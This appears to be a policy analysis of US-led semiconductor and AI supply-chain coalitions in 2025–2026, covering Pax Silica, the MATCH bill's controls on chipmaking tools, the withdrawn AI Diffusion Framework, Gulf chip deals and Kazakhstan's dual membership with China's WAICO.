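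Chen, Wu and Gorin report in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* that Taiwan, the EU and Canada attended the Pax Silica launch as "guest contributors", along with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

- The EU is now a signatory. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed on its behalf on 25 June. Germany and the Netherlands also appear as members in their own right in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Their separate membership matters because national governments issue the export licences.
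- Canada was still an observer in May, and Bean's later essay lists it with Mexico among the important countries left out.
- Taiwan has endorsed the principles without signing the declaration. It did so jointly with the United States at bilateral talks on 27 January, according to AI CERTs, and attended the June summit as a non-signatory, as TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026) reported. Many of the signatories have no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which may explain why it has not signed alongside them.

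Of the six suppliers in Just Security's proposed coalition, only Taiwan has not signed Pax Silica. This is a large exception because Taiwan dominates leading-edge fabrication. Pax Silica still includes most of the governments that could cut off supply at the choke points in chipmaking tools, but it has not asked any of them to do so.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, convened the meeting. The State Department says members now have "a common baseline" and a way to put it into practice.

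Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration's baseline, which describes two categories that the signatories want to protect. The first is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile actor a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications and the digital platforms that coordinate them. These descriptions are much broader than the entries on a control list, so a customs officer could not use them to decide whether a particular etching machine needs a licence.

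The signatories also proposed five working groups:

- policies that encourage innovation
- adoption of advanced AI in major industries
- cooperation across the supply chain
- "safe harbours" and security hubs for supply chains
- the security and resilience of AI systems.

No group is dedicated to export controls, though members could discuss them in several of the existing groups. The text creates no automatic tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). Any specific restrictions will depend on later decisions by the participants.

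Fewer than half of Pax Silica's 25 members signed in San Francisco. Of the six main suppliers, only the United States, Japan and South Korea did. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden would probably sign within days. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published on 25 November in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still referred to the United States and nine partners.

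The newspaper called the group an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. It argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive the members' own companies of a large market. The declaration does not impose a blockade, but China's suspicion is understandable. The signatories have agreed on categories of technology to keep from hostile actors and have begun working out how to do so.

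### Money announced and money committed

On 26 March 2026 the State Department announced a Pax Silica Fund and said it intended to work with Congress to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to it. Congress must appropriate the money before the department can commit it to a recipient and then pay it out, though some headlines treated it as already available. Bureaucracy Times looked for evidence of each stage in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and, as of 17 November, could not establish how much money had reached any of these stages.

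The larger figures are targets for money to be raised from others. Asia Business Daily's *US Launches $1 Trillion 'Pax Silica' Fund... Semiconductor Alliance to Counter China* describes a plan for an investment consortium that would draw more than $1 trillion from private capital and sovereign wealth funds. 3DTested, a technology site, reports a later target of $4 trillion and calls it aspirational. That would be 16,000 times the promised American contribution and two and a half times the previous year's worldwide foreign direct investment of $1.6 trillion.

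It is also unclear how firmly the outside investors have committed. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have committed funding through their sovereign wealth funds. Bean describes investment from Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and the United Arab Emirates' Mubadala as "proposed", and wants to see a few early deals.

One planned use of the fund, a system for checking cargo that would start in Panama, has reached a formal call for applications. The notice from the State Department's Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs (2026) caps an award at $50 million but lists expected funding of $0. Bureaucracy Times cautions that the zero does not prove there was no money. Bean's figure of $50 billion for this project is probably a slip. Applications closed in August, and Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received an award.

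### Is a loose agreement a weak one?

Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership. An early critique from CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argued that the criteria for joining were unclear and the commitments vague. It suggested that Washington might be choosing members more for political alignment than industrial importance, since Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands had not signed while countries without a major supply-chain choke point had. Bean's first essay called the choice of partners "haphazard" and reported that officials had rushed the preparations.

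Part of this criticism is now out of date, because Germany, the Netherlands and the EU have joined. The complaint about American conduct remains relevant. In the week of the launch, Washington announced that it had approved H200 sales to China, and it took a 25% fee on them. CEPA quotes Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, who described the policy as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." The declaration does not forbid such exemptions, and partners could claim them too.

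Bean also doubted that partners trusted the United States to maintain its policy. Chip factories and mineral refineries are often five- to ten-year investments, but the Trump administration had about three years left. Unpredictable American tariffs on the same partners added to the risk.

Defenders see advantages in the loose design. Bean's later essay calls Pax Silica the best-placed group of its kind and describes it as a hub with spokes. Members share a general declaration, and the United States then makes a separate deal with each member based on what that member can offer, such as minerals, factories, energy or capital. A binding treaty would need a common position on China, which many of these governments would struggle to reach. The Atlantic Council thinks the initiative's approach to China will affect whether some allies engage with it at all. It also sees a benefit in the breadth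 that others call unfocused. Earlier American initiatives dealt with each part of the supply chain separately, so a country could be a preferred partner in one initiative and second best in another.

The growth from seven signatories to 25 in eight months is consistent with this defence, but it is weak evidence of commitment because governments give up so little by signing. The San Francisco text, which had slightly more demanding terms, initially drew fewer signatories.

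The claim that Pax Silica can act through projects has less support so far. Bean, who favours the initiative, found few tangible results after the June summit. Examples include a training programme with Stanford University, the Panama pilot and a planned industrial hub in the Philippines, where partnerships with American companies were not yet final. Bean wanted to see investment announcements, contracts to buy minerals, construction or money in the US budget by the group's first anniversary in December 2026.

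A member can take on substantial burdens even though the declaration is non-binding. The Philippine government, for example, has agreed to develop a manufacturing and data hub the size of about 3,000 football fields in New Clark City, two hours from Manila. Officials estimate that it could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. Maxwell, citing the New York Times, reports that more than 70 organisations have formed a network against Pax Silica, and that opponents fear the hub will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Tens of thousands of people have protested.

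The loose design matters more for denying China technology than for making supply more secure. A new refinery or packaging plant makes supply more secure even if most members do nothing, so willing governments can make progress one project at a time. Denying China a chipmaking tool requires every capable supplier to refuse the sale, but each government in Pax Silica remains free to approve it.

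## How are allied suppliers brought to apply the same limits?

When one government bans a sale that others still allow, it may hurt its own companies more than the target. Suppose Chinese fabs buy $10 billion of a certain chipmaking tool each year, half of it from American firms. If the United States bans those firms from selling and suppliers in other countries replace, or "backfill", 80% of the lost sales, American firms lose $5 billion, their rivals gain $4 billion, and the fabs go without only $1 billion of equipment. In general, if rivals replace a fraction r of the lost sales, the country that imposes the ban loses 1/(1 − r) dollars of revenue for each dollar of equipment it denies the target, which is five dollars in this example.

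If every supplier withdraws at once and Chinese firms can't replace the equipment, the fabs lose all $10 billion of it. American firms still lose $5 billion in sales, but each dollar of lost sales now keeps a full dollar of equipment from the fabs.

Joint action also makes leaving more profitable. Suppose one ally's firms had $2 billion of a $10 billion annual market for equipment in China. Once everyone else has withdrawn, Chinese fabs have no supplier for the other $8 billion. If the ally's firms can supply a quarter of that, leaving the coalition brings them $4 billion a year in sales instead of nothing, and they can probably raise their prices. China's loss falls from $10 billion to $6 billion. The ally's government still benefits from the others' restrictions, while the others give up the same sales for a weaker ban.

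Suppliers of chipmaking tools are only partly interchangeable. Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, so it can take sales they lose to export limits. No American company makes advanced lithography machines like those of the Dutch firm ASML, so Washington can't withhold them without Dutch cooperation.

### The 2023 alignment on chipmaking tools

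In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China and barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese fabs, before either the Netherlands or Japan had agreed to similar rules. Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023. They did not publish it, and each government then wrote its own rules.

Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. In September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition tools. Neither government named China in its rules. Officials decide case by case, so they can refuse a Chinese fab a machine that they would let a Taiwanese fab buy, but the rules alone don't show how strict they will be.

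The three sets of controls still differed in three ways.

- Items: the first Dutch rule left out two older immersion machines, the 1970i and 1980i, which fabs can use with multi-patterning to make advanced chips.
- Facilities: American controls cover a wide range of goods going to advanced fabs and listed companies, while the Dutch and Japanese mostly control particular types of tool. A Japanese firm could therefore sell an uncontrolled tool to a fab that American firms could not supply without a licence. The gap widened in December 2024, when the United States added 140 entities, most of them Chinese, to its Entity List.
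- Servicing: ASML and Tokyo Electron could still maintain equipment at advanced Chinese fabs.

The Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, says in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China has imported hundreds of immersion DUV machines from the Netherlands. ChinaTalk estimates that allied toolmakers earn up to a quarter of their income from servicing in China.

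The three governments partly closed the gap in which items they controlled, using a method that Congress now wants to apply more widely. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over sales of the two older ASML machines to advanced Chinese fabs, however little American content the machines had. It exempted machines from any country that put them on its own control list. The Dutch government listed them in September 2024, and ASML then applied for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington. Dutch officials presented the listing as their own security decision, so it is hard to say how much the American claim influenced them.

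### How US law reaches goods made abroad

The de minimis rule depends on what a foreign product contains. An exporter applies it in four steps:

1. Find the American parts and software in the product.
2. Count only those that would need a US licence if someone sent them to the same destination on their own.
3. Divide their value by the value of the whole product.
4. Compare the result with a threshold, which is 25% for most destinations, 10% for a few such as Iran and North Korea, and zero for certain sensitive goods.

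Suppose a Japanese company sells a Chinese fab a $4 million etching tool that is subject to the ordinary 25% threshold. The tool contains $1.2 million of American parts, but only $800,000 worth would need a licence for China. The controlled share is therefore 20%, and the rule does not apply. If the company replaced $300,000 of Japanese parts with controlled American ones, the share would rise to 27.5% and the sale would need a US licence. This gives foreign toolmakers a reason to buy fewer American parts.

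Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made product can require a US licence because of how it was made, even if it contains nothing American. The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers. In general, the exporter needs a licence if the product is of a type the rule covers, is going to a country or company the rule covers, and was made either with certain American technology or software or in a factory whose main equipment came from such technology.

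The United States used a new version of the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC was making processors in Taiwan to Huawei's designs, with too little American content for the de minimis rule to apply. But TSMC made them with American equipment, and Huawei was on the Entity List, so the new rule covered them. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September.

In December 2024 the US government extended its export controls to certain advanced chipmaking tools going to China, even if their only link to the United States is that they contain a chip made in a factory that uses American equipment. Nearly all modern chipmaking tools contain such a chip.

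The US government exempted exports from 33 countries from the licence requirement, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia. If a Korean and a Japanese company offered a Chinese fab the same covered tool, the Korean company would need a US licence, while the Japanese company would need only whatever licence Japan required. This exemption matters much more to allies than the licence exception for countries with matching controls on quantum computers and similar goods. Because of it, American law does little to stop a sale that the Dutch or Japanese government approves.

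### The MATCH bill as a mechanism

The MATCH bill would make the exemption conditional. If allies did not match American controls on tools within a fixed period, the United States would apply its own rules to their exports. The table shows the timetable in the April committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What US officials must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin talks with allied supplier countries |
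| 90 days | Review which tools are choke points and which Chinese facilities matter most |
| 120 days | Report to Congress on the talks, including any incentives that allies may need |
| 180 days | Report on the gaps between American and allied controls |
| 240 days | Certify that every allied supplier has matched the controls, or list those that have not |
| Up to 300 days | The same, if the Secretary of Commerce uses the only waiver |
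| 5 years | None: the law expires |

Under the bill, an ally would have to impose country-wide controls on choke-point tools, with a presumption of denial and a licence requirement for servicing. It would also have to restrict a much wider range of goods going to "key" facilities, which include advanced Chinese fabs and any facility that belongs to a Chinese toolmaker. ChinaTalk adds that the bill singles out three chipmakers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The limits would not apply to existing foreign-owned fabs in China, so Samsung could still equip its memory plant in Xi'an.

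Under the bill, an ally could use its own legal methods as long as they had "the same practical effect". That makes the bill easier for other governments to accept, but it could also let US officials certify weaker controls to avoid a dispute.

If officials could not certify every ally, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to tools from the countries on its list. It could claim control over a machine directly, or it could restrict how toolmakers use the American parts they buy. For example, it could let the American company Cymer sell a light source to its parent ASML only if ASML did not put it in a machine for China. The bill's definition of covered goods includes any foreign product with any controlled American content, so it would include the Japanese etching tool with a 20% share and even one with a share of 0.1%.

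The bill also mentions a broad US prohibition on dealing with goods exported, or about to be exported, in breach of the rules. It already covers servicing, so American officials could use it against engineers who maintain such a machine. The servicing requirement isn't limited to the countries on the list. If the Netherlands refused to comply and Japan agreed, Japanese engineers might still need US licences at first.

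US officials could release an ally from American controls once it had adopted all the required controls itself. If they found that the ally had later weakened its controls, they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. They could act even if the ally kept its law but began to approve too many licences. Under the text, officials "may" release an ally but "shall" reimpose the controls, so an ally that complied would have no guarantee of release. A firmer promise would give it a better reason to comply.

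The House text of the bill would bind a president more tightly than the present regulations do, but it would expire after five years. ChinaTalk's description of the bill as making the controls almost immutable therefore goes too far for this version.

### Which deadline stands?

The original bill gave allies 150 days, and supporters often quote that figure. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group associated with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, cited it when endorsing the bill on 2 April. The Vandenberg Coalition still used it in June, although the committee had released the longer timetable in April.

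The correct figure for the House drafts is 240 days. It appears again in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The amendment kept the 60-day waiver and required officials to consult allies when choosing which tools and facilities to control.

Chinese fabs can use the extra time to stockpile. If they kept buying immersion DUV machines at the 2024 rate of 90 a year and needed only 20, as in the earlier calculation of delay, 150 days would give them enough spare machines for about 17 months of expansion. With 240 days they could cover about 28 months, and with the waiver almost three years. Under the House texts, a Secretary of Commerce who used the waiver would have to tell Congress what officials were doing to prevent stockpiling.

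Lawmakers have also softened the bill in other ways. The original U.S. Senate version set a policy of denying licences for goods going to covered facilities, whereas the House committee text sets only a presumption of denial. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* reports that an amended version dropped blanket restrictions on some tools, including those for cryogenic etching, which cuts very fine features at low temperatures.

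The bill's prospects were uncertain for most of 2026. In July the technology industry strongly opposed it and two related bills on AI chips, according to a news report that Senator Banks's office (2026) republished. In August Semafor reported that the White House was also opposed, while three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep the bills in the final defence legislation.

On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might have to wait until the following year. Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the negotiated defence bill, which included the act. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week.

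McGuire said this version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several critical advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. The report citing him does not give the deadline, so the 240 days in the April and June texts may have changed. If the deadline is the same and the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026, allies will have until late August 2027, or late October with the waiver.

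### The Dutch case and the sponsors' reply

The Dutch government has opposed the bill for months. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, came away irritated from talks in Washington in June. In November the government formally rejected the bill, calling its reach over ASML's sales in China unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerdsma and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, have promised to do everything in their power to stop it, and Sjoerdsma planned further talks in Washington on 9 and 10 December.

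The Dutch government's main argument is that the Netherlands must decide for itself what Dutch companies may export. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, takes a similar position and wants allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation. Under the House texts, American officials would judge whether Dutch law was strict enough and whether Dutch officials were applying it properly.

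IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) lists economic risk to ASML and sovereignty among the reasons the Dutch rejected the act. Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's net revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, though this estimate predates the December changes.

The Dutch also judge security for themselves. In March 2023, then trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher told parliament that the new controls had three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding unwanted long-term dependencies and preserving Dutch technological leadership. A government with these aims could block sales of the best machines to China and still approve older ones, especially if the revenue helped to pay for ASML's research. The Dutch have withheld EUV machines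 and extended their controls several times, so the disagreement is mostly about how far the controls should go and who should decide.

The sponsors reply that American companies carry an unfair share of the burden. The United States restricted its own toolmakers assuming that its allies would follow, but they did so only in part. ChinaTalk finds this argument persuasive, though it is otherwise doubtful about the bill's effects. The House texts would bar any waiver that harmed American companies' technology leadership relative to their allied competitors.

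The sponsors' fairness argument is strongest on servicing, which only American firms have had to give up. It is weaker on sales, because the three leading American toolmakers still sold China more equipment in 2024 than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. It also doesn't settle the dispute over sovereignty, because the two governments could agree on equal burdens without the United States imposing them.

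ChinaTalk argues that the Dutch and Japanese have already accepted some American authority over their products. Where their own enforcement is lacking, they have tacitly allowed the United States to use the foreign direct product rule to stop smuggling through third countries. The bill would require a much larger concession, because blocking a sale that The Hague has approved would overrule Dutch policy, while stopping smugglers supports it.

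### Threats, compensation and shared licensing

A threat like the one in the MATCH bill costs the US budget very little and sets a deadline for allies to decide. It also counters the temptation to leave the coalition, because a company that stopped applying the limits would face American penalties. In the example at the start of this section, leaving brought one ally's firms $4 billion a year in sales. Those firms would stay if they expected the penalty to cost them more than the profit on those sales.

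The threat of penalties works only if the allies believe it. ChinaTalk says the United States could in theory fine ASML and Tokyo Electron, seize their assets or cut them off from American technology, but it doubts that Washington would go that far. Cutting off ASML would greatly harm the United States and its partners, because Intel, Samsung and TSMC depend on its EUV machines. Fines and limits on particular parts are more believable. The bill would require controls to be extended, but enforcement would still depend on an administration that has opposed it.

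Allies can also resist. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk considers a similar outcome less likely now, because the American, Dutch and Japanese governments have been negotiating for years and the Dutch and Japanese have commercial interests at stake rather than their energy supply. The EU's 1996 Blocking Statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. It does not currently cover US export controls, but if the EU extended it to them, ASML could be unable to obey both American and European law.

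A threat may also become less effective each time Washington uses it, since toolmakers will look for ways to do without American parts. With a zero threshold they would have to remove every controlled part, which is much harder than staying below 25%. Replacing something as specialised as ASML's light source could take years.

One approach is to compensate allies for the sales they give up and leave the decision to them. ChinaTalk notes that the Senate version of the bill emphasizes "positive incentives" more than the House version does, and the House text would have officials assess what incentives allies need.

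By a rough estimate, compensating ASML for $9 billion in lost annual sales could cost about $4.5 billion a year, because the company keeps about half of its revenue after direct production costs. That is 18 times the $250 million that the State Department wants for the Pax Silica Fund. The loss would be smaller if ASML could sell the same machines to fabs elsewhere, which is plausible while demand for AI chips is high. Even so, politicians would find it hard to justify large payments to a very profitable company, and ASML would have an incentive to exaggerate its losses. Partners could instead offer orders for new fabs, research money or better access to American AI chips. Compensation also would not address the Dutch objection to foreign control if the United States still decided who had complied.

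Shared licensing addresses that objection more directly. Members would agree on a list of tools and common licensing rules, and would have to consult one another before approving a sale that another member had refused. The Australia Group, in which about 40 governments coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, has a "no undercut" policy of this kind. Such a rule reduces backfilling and gives each member some confidence that the others are also refusing sales. Shared licensing is slower than a threat, though, and a member that values the Chinese market highly can still hold out for weak rules.

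These methods can work together. The 2024 arrangement for ASML's older machines combined an American claim of control with a way for the Dutch to substitute their own controls. The MATCH bill would use the same combination on a larger scale, but with no payment and little shared decision-making. Under its June text, American officials would consult allies on which tools to control, but only the Americans would judge whether each ally had complied.

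Allies would have no equivalent power over American export licences. If a shared system had covered chips as well as chipmaking tools, the Dutch and Japanese governments could have objected when the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

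## How are countries between the two camps treated?

Most countries make neither advanced chips nor the machines that produce them. They matter to a coalition mainly as buyers, because they can host large data centres, resell chips or choose Chinese suppliers. To decide how much access to give them, the United States has tried sorting them into fixed tiers with published limits, negotiating with them one at a time, and offering them conditional membership of a group.

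Under fixed tiers, buyers know in advance what they can buy, but countries that consider themselves friends can take offence at where they are placed. In a negotiated deal, Washington can ask for whatever a particular country has to offer, but other buyers can't predict their own terms. Membership conditions are easy to write but have little effect unless the organiser is willing to expel members that break them.

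### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a week before it left office in January 2025. Harithas (2025) explains in an analysis for CSIS that earlier rules had focused on China and a few other countries. The framework went much further, regulating how many chips countries could import, where companies could install them and how they had to secure them.

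Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists the countries in each tier. The top tier had the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The bottom tier had Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The tiers also split the EU's single market, with ten member states in the top tier and 17 in the middle.

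The framework capped chip exports to middle-tier countries by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The rule allowed each middle-tier country 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 49,900 H100s or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at 36,000 TPP each.

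The other limits convert in the same way.

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary cap for a middle-tier country | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Cap for a country whose government aligned its policies | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National trusted operator | about 5.07 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the national cap, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its cap, gaining 50,000 chips, by signing an arrangement that aligned its export control, clean energy and technology security policies with American ones.

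A trusted data-centre operator could go well beyond the national cap. Companies based in any country outside the bottom tier could apply for national status, which gave them their own allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists some of the requirements, including checks on ownership, staff and supply chains, and compliance with the US government's stricter standard for cloud security. Companies based in the top tier could apply for universal status, which let them place up to 7% of their worldwide AI computing capacity in any one middle-tier country. A cloud company with the equivalent of two million H100s could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, almost three times the national cap of 50,000. The framework therefore limited countries less tightly than the cap suggests, but it favoured large American cloud companies over local ones.

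In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the framework and not enforce it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department kept older rules from 2023, which required a licence to export advanced chips to the Gulf or Central Asia, but not for most sales to India, Singapore, Malaysia or the Philippines. The withdrawal therefore freed some middle-tier countries from a limit that was about to begin, while the Gulf states still had to negotiate.

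### The Gulf chip deals

The United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans that month for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, the old national cap, draws about 63 megawatts before cooling, so the planned campus would have roughly 80 times that power.

In return for access to American chips, the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. The country also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including safeguards against chip diversion. American companies would operate data centres in the Emirates and sell cloud services from them. The United States would gain investment, customers and some control over who used the chips, and the Emirates would become a regional centre for AI.

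The announcement did not license any shipments. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. It attached security and reporting requirements. Even if each chip had only the TPP of a B200, each company's share would total 1.26 billion TPP, about 1.6 times the old cap for a whole country, though a trusted operator could have bought more than that under the framework. The larger change was that a company's access now depended on a bargain between governments, which could include investment unrelated to the security of its data centres.

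G42 also offers some of the best evidence that access to American technology can persuade others to align with the United States. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, the company had begun to remove Chinese equipment from its systems under American pressure. Unlike a general promise to be a trusted partner, removing equipment is expensive, and inspectors can check that it has been done.

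The deals expose the coalition to the risk of war in the Gulf, which has little to do with China. According to The National, Jacob Helberg said in March 2026 that the war in Iran had made the partnership with the Emirates more meaningful, and warned of cables and ports becoming a battlefield. That danger is a reason not to put too much of the coalition's compute in the region.

### Security clauses in trade agreements

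Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States in October 2025. In exchange for a 19% tariff on most of its goods and exemptions for others, Malaysia agreed to open its markets further and accepted several clauses on economic security.

Under one clause, if the United States restricts imports from a third country for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia is to adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for doing so. Another clause, on exports, provides for cooperation on sensitive technology, alignment with unilateral US export controls, and steps to stop companies from backfilling. This goes much further than the Pax Silica Declaration. The agreement also lets the United States restore higher tariffs if Malaysia makes a new trade agreement with a country that threatens essential US interests.

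Malaysian critics called the terms a surrender of sovereignty. The government replied that the clause on imports applied only to shared security concerns and that Malaysian law would still govern. Both sides could find support in the text. The word "shared" gives Malaysia room to refuse, but the export clause refers to American controls that Malaysia has no part in writing. China told Malaysia that it had grave concerns about the agreement.

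The United States signed a similar agreement with Cambodia on the same day. The Diffusion Framework had put Cambodia in the bottom tier with China, so a country's position can change faster through negotiation than through a published list. Thailand and Vietnam issued looser joint statements that left the details for later. Indonesia signed a full agreement in February 2026.

A clause of this kind lasts only as long as the other government values what it received in return. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, which weakened the threat that had led South-East Asian governments to negotiate. The clauses are better evidence of what Washington wants from these governments than of what the governments will do.

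In July 2025, before it signed the agreement, Malaysia began to require a permit for the export or transit of advanced American AI chips. The rule protects Malaysia's access to American technology without obliging it to follow every future American control.

### China's framework and the August letter

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will promote international cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The aims it lists do not require members to buy Chinese chips or stop buying American ones.

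The founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, all in the bottom tier of the old American framework. They also include Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) adds Brazil, Serbia and ten African countries. China has attracted several governments that the United States also wants as customers.

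In August, three weeks after Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on AI opportunity at the June summit. The Jerusalem Post carried the Reuters report as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica Declaration was a commitment that a country could not combine with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China. Some of the 35 countries had not joined Pax Silica, so if they joined a conflicting initiative, they would lose only the chance to join Pax Silica.

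An American official explained the reasoning to Reuters, doubting that a country could credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing one (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*). The argument would be stronger if WAICO gave China access to its members' data centres or supply chains. *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) suggests looking at what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether it affects any Pax Silica project.

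There is no public confirmation that the State Department sent the letter. The draft was undated, Reuters could not find out when officials meant to send it, and the department declined to comment on leaked documents. A week later, the department had not publicly adopted the position. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington in September as signalling that dual membership might not be possible, which is weaker than an order to leave.

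Kazakhstan's embassy did not respond to Reuters. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* found that on 22 October the country was still in both Pax Silica and WAICO, the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories to belong to both. China's embassy in Washington objected to politicising technology. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the American approach coercive and predicted that it would fail.

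Kazakhstan depends heavily on American technology. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200 chips, and the first opened late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. It also plans a site with 100,000 AI chips. Even if these were all H100s, they would be twice the old national cap. The United States would hurt Kazakhstan far more by refusing licences than by removing it from Pax Silica.

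But a coalition that wants minerals from neutral countries can't treat them only as customers. Driving Kazakhstan away would hurt the United States too. Kazakhstan produced about 40% of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. A Kazakh company also plans to produce gallium, which would help Pax Silica's members rely less on China.

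### India, Singapore and the Philippines

India had objected to its place in the middle tier. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica and issued a joint trade statement with the United States that promised more trade in AI processors and cooperation on export controls. It has stayed out of WAICO. Access seems to have worked as an incentive, though India's rivalry with China gives it other reasons to work with Washington.

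Singapore makes around 10% of the world's chips, according to *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* (Ang, 2025). Academics in Singapore told Ang that the United States valued the country's regulation, finance and data centres, and that Singapore gained a say in joint projects and some protection against shortages. The tiers were so coarse that Singapore, in the middle tier, had the same cap as countries with almost no chip industry.

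The Philippines offers land, minerals and labour more than it seeks chips. It joined Pax Silica on 16 April 2026 and announced the New Clark City hub the same day. *Trump's Philippines Visit Sparks Protests Over US-led Pax Silica Project* (Le, 2026) reports that officials estimated the project could attract $70 billion of investment and create about 200,000 jobs. The government hopes the country will move from basic semiconductor work into more valuable stages of production.

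There is also a security motive. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* argues that the hub would give the United States and its allies a stronger reason to protect shipping around the Philippines, which has a maritime dispute with China. Manila was already working closely with Washington on defence, so its membership is weak evidence that it aligned because of technology.

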